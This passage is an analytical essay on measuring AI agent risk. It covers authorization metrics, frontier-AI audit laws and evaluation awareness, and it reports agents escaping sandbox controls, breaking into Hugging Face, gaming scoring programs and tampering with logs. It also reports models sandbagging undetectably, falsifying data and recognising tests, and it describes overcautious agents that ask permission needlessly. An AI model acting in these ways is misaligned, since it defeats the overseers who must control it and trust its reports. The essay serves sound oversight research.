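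Yu and colleagues think that fairness measures succeeded partly because they suited scholars, businesses, advocates and the media at once, and that these measures also narrowed the discussion to technical terms. They expect easy-to-read safety scores to do the same.

### Measurement theory for agents

Tests of agents add more steps at which validity can be lost. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, distinguishes three: writing the tasks, simulating the users or surroundings, and judging the results. If these steps preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole test preserves at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this calculation as a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, and he could not estimate the figure for judging in any of the five benchmark setups he examined, so the three steps are more useful as a checklist than as a formula.

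Each stage can fail badly. Caban cites a benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, and a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. That correction matters when failures are uncommon. Two judges who each flag 8% of runs at random will agree on about 85% of all runs, mostly because neither flags them.

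A low rate of overstepping can also mean that an agent is too timid. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities, where more is better, from propensities, where both too much and too little cause failure. In one of their examples, a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a reckless model and an overcautious one both choose badly. Their formula for the chance of success on a task, slightly simplified, is:

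P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the limits of the range that suits the task. σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, a controls how steep it is, and A scales the peak to 1. If θ is far below l or far above u, one of the two σ terms is close to zero, and so is P.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested traits such as risk aversion and introversion, not respect for authorization. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks they had held back, which gives some reason to hope that a propensity can be more than an average over the situations a tester chose. An interview agent that asks permission before every click never oversteps, but it saves the recruiter little work. In practice, this means measuring both how often the agent exceeds its authorization and how often it asks for permission it doesn't need.

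### Where the system ends

The result also depends on where the authorization boundary is set. In OpenAI's simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol had an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added the default user instructions, which tell the agent when to ask for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

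A company deciding whether to use an agent should test it with those instructions and with the people who approve its requests, for the same reason that a test of COMPAS should include the judge. But it should keep separate counts of the attempts that succeed and those that a person or a filter stops. Otherwise, a careless agent with a vigilant supervisor gets the same score as a careful agent, even though it would exceed its authorization more often when the supervisor is away.

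### A specification for the interview agent

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim supported | With the company's current instructions and permissions, this version of the agent attempts to overstep in fewer than 1% of ordinary interview-scheduling tasks. |
| Overstepping | Using an account, record or system outside a written list, in a way that the person who set the task would strongly object to. |
| Unit counted | One task from a fresh start, counted once however many times the agent oversteps. No run can see what another left behind. The company reports the worst action in each run by severity, and whether anything stopped it. |
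| Population of tasks | 1,000 requests drawn at random from the past three months, replayed on a copy of the company's systems. Another 200 contain obstacles such as a locked calendar, and the company reports them separately. |
| Judging | Two people read every run. They first practice on 200 runs, half with planted violations, until their chance-corrected agreement reaches 0.80, the level Caban proposes for decisions about deployment. |
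| Result needed | At most three runs with overstepping in 1,000, which puts the top of the 95% interval at 0.9%. With four, it is just above 1%. |
| Reported alongside | The share of tasks the agent left undone, or interrupted someone about, although it had permission to go ahead. |
| Known gaps | Other jobs and instructions, open internet access, attackers, agents that work together, very rare but severe actions, and models that behave differently when they recognize a test. |
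| Result that would retire it | The agent passes, but the same judges then find overstepping in 18 or more of 1,000 live tasks. The whole 95% interval for real use would then be above 1%. |

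## Audits and thresholds for frontier AI, judged by the hiring experience

The company that wrote the specification for its interview agent could also pick the judges, keep the results to itself, or raise the 1% limit without telling anyone. Developers of frontier models have had much the same freedom. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws about outside audits, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

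The questions that exposed the weaknesses of New York City's hiring law, such as who is covered and who picks the auditor, apply to these schemes too.

### Four schemes compared

The Illinois column below follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. The California column combines two laws from September 2026, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The EU column covers models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones. The accord's wording comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

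| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Auditors. No developer has to hire one | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | The six companies that signed |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | Whoever wants an audit, including the company under assessment | The Commission evaluates models itself or appoints experts | Each company makes its own arrangements |
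| What does the auditor measure? | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own safety framework | SB 813: risks, by methods the auditor proposes. AB 1405: controls that state law requires | Compliance with the AI Act, and systemic risk | Whether the company's controls work "as intended" |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No right of access, but AB 1405 reports must state the gaps | Documents, and the model itself, including source code | Not specified |
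| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | Information about the auditors, not audit results | A list of the covered models | No duty to publish |
| Who must act on a bad result? | The developer, which the state can fine for breaking its own framework | Nobody, though a court may consider the audit | The developer, if the Commission tells it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model | The company, under a board committee |
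| Who checks compliance? | The state attorney general | A state agency, which checks only the auditors | The Commission | Nobody outside the company |

The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, or 600 times Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation. But the Commission decides when to evaluate a model, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year.

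### Illinois audits a company against its own rules

Illinois avoids the worst problem with New York's law, which was that nobody could tell which employers it covered. Illinois bases coverage on computing power and revenue, which are harder to adjust than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. From January 2027, covered developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Researchers can then look for an audit from each company on the list. A developer that never files won't be listed, but outsiders should notice because few companies train models this large. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

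The developer chooses the auditor, so strict auditors may lose customers, as in New York. But the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result, and neither side is allowed to have a financial interest in the other.

The larger weakness is that the auditor checks compliance without having to test a model, and the act doesn't set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each developer must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify those capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, lists material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

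Suppose developer A promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 5% of simulated cyberattacks, while developer B sets its threshold at 30%. Both release a model that succeeds in 20%, without extra safeguards. A has violated its framework and can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. B passes its audit with an equally dangerous model, so developers have a reason to promise less.

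The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and security. It must describe what it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow. The report must also explain the auditor's method, which gives outsiders some chance of spotting an audit as uninformative as the ones in New York that used random scores.

### California regulates the auditors first

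In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Under the law, no developer has to undergo one. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which propose their own benchmarks and methods. A developer might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm, a court can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

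An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analyzed, included a standards commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law includes neither.

AB 1405 applies from 2029 to anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws. These auditors must register, can't evaluate their own work, and can't assign someone who worked on the same subject for the client in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Each report must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. A similar rule in New York would have made it harder to declare that a tool had passed when most applicants' demographic data was missing. However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it.

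### The accord leaves the details to the companies

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on September 29. They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

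The outside evaluator checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. A monitor that the company designed to cover only released models could pass the evaluation while missing everything that happens during training.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump called the approach "self-policing". But the signers wrote that it may make sense to put these steps into law as the technology develops. A federal task force announced on October 4 has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

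### Thresholds that developers write themselves

Federal agencies set the same four-fifths threshold for every employer. Frontier developers each write their own thresholds, usually as descriptions of dangerous abilities.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. Models at the "High" level need sufficient safeguards before release, and those at "Critical" also need them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A Critical rating does not prevent release. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September 2026 and still released it, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities.

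Anthropic's CB-1 level concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 level concerns help with novel ones. Reaching either level calls for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic judges whether a model has reached it.

Checking whether a model is Critical is much harder than recalculating an impact ratio, because an outsider would need the model without its safeguards, a set of difficult tests, and some way to decide what counts as "well-defended".

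A developer can also change its threshold or what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But Anthropic was able to release itself from its own pledge, whereas in hiring even the EEOC can't withdraw the four-fifths rule entirely on its own.

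The Illinois act would allow such a rewrite. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. After that, the auditor checks the developer against the new version.

### What happened to the September pledges

Audits of paperwork can miss what a model does while the company is still training it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version can miss this too. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Apollo says the incident had its origins much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with an employee's access. Apollo has an interest in this because it was hoping to become one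 of those evaluators.

Anthropic promised such access in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

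Whether the Accenture arrangement would satisfy the new laws depends on their wording. Illinois forbids a "financial interest in the other party", which might not cover a joint business group. AB 1405 more broadly forbids any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

The next arrangement was stronger. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't block publication and can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.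 METR can tell the public that it removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, and he expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having none. The comparison is also weak because Anthropic chose to invite METR, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

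OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met it while falling short of Altman's pledge.

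### Compliance data is not an evaluation

Once audits and incident reports exist, people will use them to decide which developer is safest. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this went wrong with self-driving cars. California required companies to report "disengagements", in which the automated system stops driving during a test. The state did not intend these reports to be used for ranking companies, which tested on different roads with different vehicles. Lin and colleagues identify four mismatches between such data and claims about safety, each of which could also occur with frontier models.

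- Construct. The recorded event is not the quality people care about. An Illinois audit shows whether a developer followed its framework, which is at best a proxy for safety.
- Exposure. A company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. If developer A has 3 incidents in 100 million agent tasks and developer B has 6 in a billion, B has twice the incidents but a fifth of the rate.
- Domain. A result from dry suburban streets may not hold in snow, and a result from office tasks may not hold for agents with open internet access.
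- Capture. The count depends on what a company notices and records. Suppose A's agents cause ten incidents and its monitors catch 20% of them, while B's agents cause five and its monitors catch 80%. A reports two and B reports four, so the safer developer looks twice as dangerous.

Illinois will collect reports of critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. The unsanctioned actions that AISI found in July 2026 would probably not qualify, because nobody is known to have been harmed and the most serious deception targeted an outsider, not the developer. A year without reports in Illinois would therefore not show that agents had stayed within their authorization.

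Evaluators with better data tend to be less independent of the company they evaluate. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo rides with benchmarks for human drivers. The researchers could account for how far the cars had driven because they had access to Waymo's mileage records, but Waymo was also involved in the study. Embedded evaluators are one attempt to give people who don't work for a company access to such records.

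Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state, before anyone interprets the data, what they claim, what they measured and under which conditions. For an Illinois audit, an honest version might be: "In 2028 this developer followed its own framework, apart from the deviations listed. The auditor did not test whether the framework keeps the risk low."

### Is an imperfect audit better than none?

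Supporters of early audit duties expect such duties to create the expertise that audits need. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives people about a year and a half to build it. Citizen Portal reported that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, speaking at a hearing on AB 1405, called the bill "a good first step" and compared AI audits to audited financial statements.

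Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She argued that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. Her members would have to pay for audits, but the objection is a good one. An auditor in Illinois will check each developer against rules that the developer wrote, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that other companies also follow.

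New York's experience supports both sides. Its law created a market for auditors but also produced some worthless audits, which researchers could expose because the audits were public. Bad early audits can help people develop better ones if outsiders can see how the auditors did the work. Illinois and METR's agreement with Anthropic both partly meet this condition. California's AB 1405 doesn't, because a developer could pay for an audit, keep the report private and still advertise that a registered auditor had examined its controls. California could fix much of this by requiring any company that cites an audit to publish the auditor's list of what was not assessed.

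## Where catastrophic risks differ from fairness harms as things to measure

An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio because employers turn down thousands of people and keep records of who they were. Nobody has records like that for AI catastrophes. Fairness researchers also had advantages they seldom needed to mention: the tools they tested could not recognize an audit, the test items could be public, and the people harmed could complain. Researchers who measure catastrophic risk lack some of these advantages and have others only in a weaker form.

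### No events to count

ProPublica's published counts cover 6,150 Black and White defendants, and police rearrested 2,867 of them within two years. With that many cases, even a gap of a few percentage points between groups is easy to detect. An AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people has never happened, so there are no cases from which to estimate a base rate.

A tester can still learn something from failures that don't happen. Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

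1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

According to the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean runs | The failure rate could still be as high as |
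|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and neither model was flagged at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even with no such flags, Astra's true rate could still be about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, it would take about 55 of these actions a day if people gave it a million such tasks a day.

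This calculation also assumes that OpenAI's monitor catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 1 in 9,000. The monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there.

A larger problem is that real use may differ from the test. Suppose a company collects 3 million clean runs, but 1% of its real tasks are of a kind the test left out. If the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish. Repeating the same test would never reveal this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs.

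This difference is absolute for human extinction, since nobody would be left to record even one case. It is much weaker for smaller failures. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, which is enough to count.

### Averages that hide the worst case

An impact ratio gives every rejection the same weight. This is crude but usually tolerable, because losing an interview is a harm of roughly similar size for most applicants. AI failures vary far more, as these two invented agents show:

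| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it fails | 1 task in 1,000 | 1 task in a million |
| Cost of each failure | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Average cost per task | $1 | $1,000 |
| Failures expected in a test of 10,000 tasks | 10 | 0.01 |

Agent B has a 99% chance of passing the test without a failure. Testers would then probably call it the safer agent, although on average it does 1,000 times as much harm as agent A. They could compare the agents correctly if they knew the true averages, but nearly all of agent B's average comes from an event that is probably too rare to appear in a test of this size.

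Ratios have a similar problem. OpenAI could report that Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol at severity level 3 or above, but both had zero flags at the top level, so no ratio can be calculated there.

Großmann gives three reasons why rare failures matter more as AI spreads. A system that people use millions of times has more chances to fail. One failure can also affect many other systems, for example if an agent copies itself. And competition may favor agents that perform well at the expense of alignment. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of tasks accounts only for the first reason.

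Fairness measures leave out severity too. A false positive rate is the same whether the wrongly flagged defendants spend one night in jail or a year. Both fairness and safety testers can report results by severity, as OpenAI does, but safety testers may have no results for the most severe harms.

### Models that recognize a test

To check a hiring tool for bias, a lawyer can change one fact on a résumé and run the tool again, and it will score the new version the same way it scores any other résumé. Companies can cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, but someone has to decide to cheat, whereas a language model may detect a test without anyone having designed it to.

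*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model answered several questions about where a transcript came from, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. Writing style may explain part of these scores. In a separate experiment on transcripts of real use, the model that had written the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have accounted for none.

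These scores measure what models can do when asked. To find out whether models think about tests unprompted, evaluators read the models' reasoning. Li and colleagues cite the figures in the first two rows below, and the rest come from OpenAI's report on Astra.

| Model and setting | Reasoning that mentioned a test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, 2025 | Up to a third of runs |
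| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Rose from 20% to 80% during training |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, 2026 | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same coding tasks | 9.6% |
| The real coding work behind those tasks, several models | 0.76% |

The tests are not comparable, but newer models seem to mention testing more often. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. The last row shows that models sometimes suspect they are being tested when they are doing real work.

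A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this inside six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations fairly well, scoring above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did. The percentages in the table therefore probably underestimate how often models recognize a test.

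Researchers have less evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, and most other results changed little, according to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol after leaving out the coding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity level 3, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain its advantage. This check can't exclude tasks in which a model recognized the test without saying so.

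Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained what harm false data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, that should put the rate below 1 in 6,667. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognized the tests and Apollo had only three days. Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment at all, because the model so often mentioned being tested.

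Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI reports that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated while attacking targets in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the result is little evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI points out that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

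A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is probably the deepest difference between AI safety and algorithmic fairness, because a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of 30,000 clean runs, the tester has learned only as much as from 15,000, and if it recognizes all of them, the tester has learned nothing about real use. Making tests more realistic does help. OpenAI checked the realism of its coding test by asking another model to tell the simulated runs from the originals. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

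### When a failed test means a weak tester

Gender Shades counted mistakes that products made on ordinary photographs. Testing for dangerous abilities is harder because it means finding out what a model could do for a determined user. Researchers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and if they do it badly, the model will look less capable than it is.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two well-known benchmarks. It identified at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% when asked about the transcript's origin. A researcher who had asked only about motive would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could not recognize these benchmarks. Questions chosen for one model also worked much less well on some others, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing questions separately for each model.

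A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." The experiment doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, although one OpenAI researcher said publicly that he was very worried this was happening.

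A good score on WinoBias is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar limit, since they can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This matters less for the most influential fairness studies, such as Gender Shades and ProPublica's, because they found a fault. But a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs to show that a dangerous ability is absent, and has to rely on the weaker kind of result. The developer could at least publish how many hours the testers spent, which tools they had, and how many attempts they made.

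### Tests that nobody can publish

Blodgett and her colleagues could find the faults in CrowS-Pairs because its 1,508 sentence pairs were public. A test of whether a model can help make a dangerous virus might contain some of the instructions for making one, so publishing the test could help someone do it.

Publication can spoil harmless tests too. Großmann describes an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Models could therefore score better after training on descriptions of how testing works, even if the questions were not in their training data.

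How much must be kept secret depends on the test, and most safety tests are not about viruses. Li and colleagues, for example, released their transcripts and software openly. Fairness auditors also withhold some material, as Raji and Buolamwini did with their photographs. When test items are dangerous, a developer can show them to a few vetted outsiders and publish only the method and results. But a few reviewers will miss faults that a research community would find, as the people who checked CrowS-Pairs did.

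### Nobody to bring the complaint

The women in the hiring example said what was wrong, which gave the auditor something to measure, and they could sue if the company ignored the result. But the victims of a future disaster don't know who they are, and no court will hear a claim for an injury that hasn't happened. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards is also a weaker deterrent, because a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay its victims at most a tenth of their losses.

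In practice, victims of discrimination often can't complain either. Many applicants never learn that a tool scored them, and most of the test calls to New York City's helpline never reached the agency responsible. Some safety rules can be enforced without a victim. The Illinois attorney general, for instance, can fine a developer that breaks its own framework before anyone is hurt. But regulators can't easily replace the people who object that a measure leaves out what matters. Defendants wrongly labeled high risk gave people a reason to look beyond Northpointe's preferred figure, but no identifiable group has the same stake in questioning how a developer measures the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

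### The case for continuity

Some researchers think this contrast is overstated. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe object to treating accidents as faults in a technical design. The 2016 agenda sorted safety problems by where in the design process they arose. Raji and Dobbe compared this scheme with real cases to find what it leaves out. If systems already in use fail in these ways, safety researchers can study those cases without waiting for a catastrophe.

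*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the perspective of system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system, including its operators and managers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also places AI safety in a longer tradition, drawing on research into aviation, hospitals and other complex systems. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson make a more political argument in a 2023 *Science* editorial. They want a wider group than technologists to decide which risks count, much as Jacobs and Wallach want the people affected to help define fairness.

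Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) goes furthest in weakening the contrast between catastrophic risks and fairness harms. People usually picture a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative kind, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

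If some catastrophes happen this way, two of the differences shrink. The smaller harms occur now, so researchers can count them, and they happen to people who can complain. Fairness measures might then help measure catastrophic risk. But counting the harms doesn't show where the threshold is. A society might absorb 1,000 of them a year without lasting damage and break down at 1,100, and a steady record up to that point would give little warning.

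Feedback makes such thresholds harder to predict. Großmann cites a study of software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The police then record more crime there, so the software sends still more of them. This can happen even if the records are accurate wherever police are present. He also responds to the objection that safety research should concentrate on catastrophes and leave lesser harms to others, arguing that it assumes people can tell in advance which harms will grow into catastrophes.

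The continuity argument is convincing about which people and institutions a measurement should include, and it extends the lesson about courts from the abstraction traps. But it doesn't help much with evaluation awareness or elicitation. A model that behaves differently during tests causes the same difficulty whether the harm is a leaked calendar or a mass-casualty attack.

### Counting what happened at Hugging Face

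The agent incidents of 2026 gave safety researchers some real events to count. The largest happened in July, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face.

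METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, the agents worked out within four hours how to cheat on every task in the hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Großmann quotes one agent, which noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it."

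The incident can be counted in several ways. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly. People had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. Closer investigation of the same event raised the count several hundredfold. For the rule of three, all 700 attackers should probably count as a single failure, because they worked together.

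Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the origins of the Hugging Face breach to May 7, during an internal test of an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot".

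### How far a near miss predicts a disaster

Nuclear engineers have long experience with such warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake and took more than two hours to block the leak, and part of the core melted. Nobody had passed on the lesson from Davis-Besse to them.

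US nuclear regulators have since used such precursors to estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to count. For each serious event, they calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 20 events, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown. That adds up to 0.02 expected meltdowns, or one every 50,000 reactor-years.

In the same calculation for AI, people can count breaches, but nobody can say how likely the Hugging Face breach was to become a catastrophe. If one person thinks the chance was 1 in 100 and another thinks 1 in a million, their estimates of the overall risk will differ by a factor of 10,000. Nuclear engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, and a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. A new model may be better at evading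 the safeguards that stopped the old one.

A count of precursors can also fall without the danger falling. In a test that OpenAI based on the breach, Astra never attacked the off-limits targets, whereas Sol had attacked them in more than half of its runs. Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, did not find such drops encouraging and compared them to "whack-a-mole", because a developer may fix specific behaviors without fixing their cause. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, although it does penalize cheating in general. AISI's results partly support Greenblatt's worry, because Astra still attacked outsiders in 12% of runs in a different simulation.

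Precursors are most informative when the disaster would be a larger version of the same event. The breach is therefore better evidence about large cyberattacks by AI agents than about a person using a chatbot to design a weapon. Even for cyberattacks, someone has to find out how close each near miss came to disaster. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
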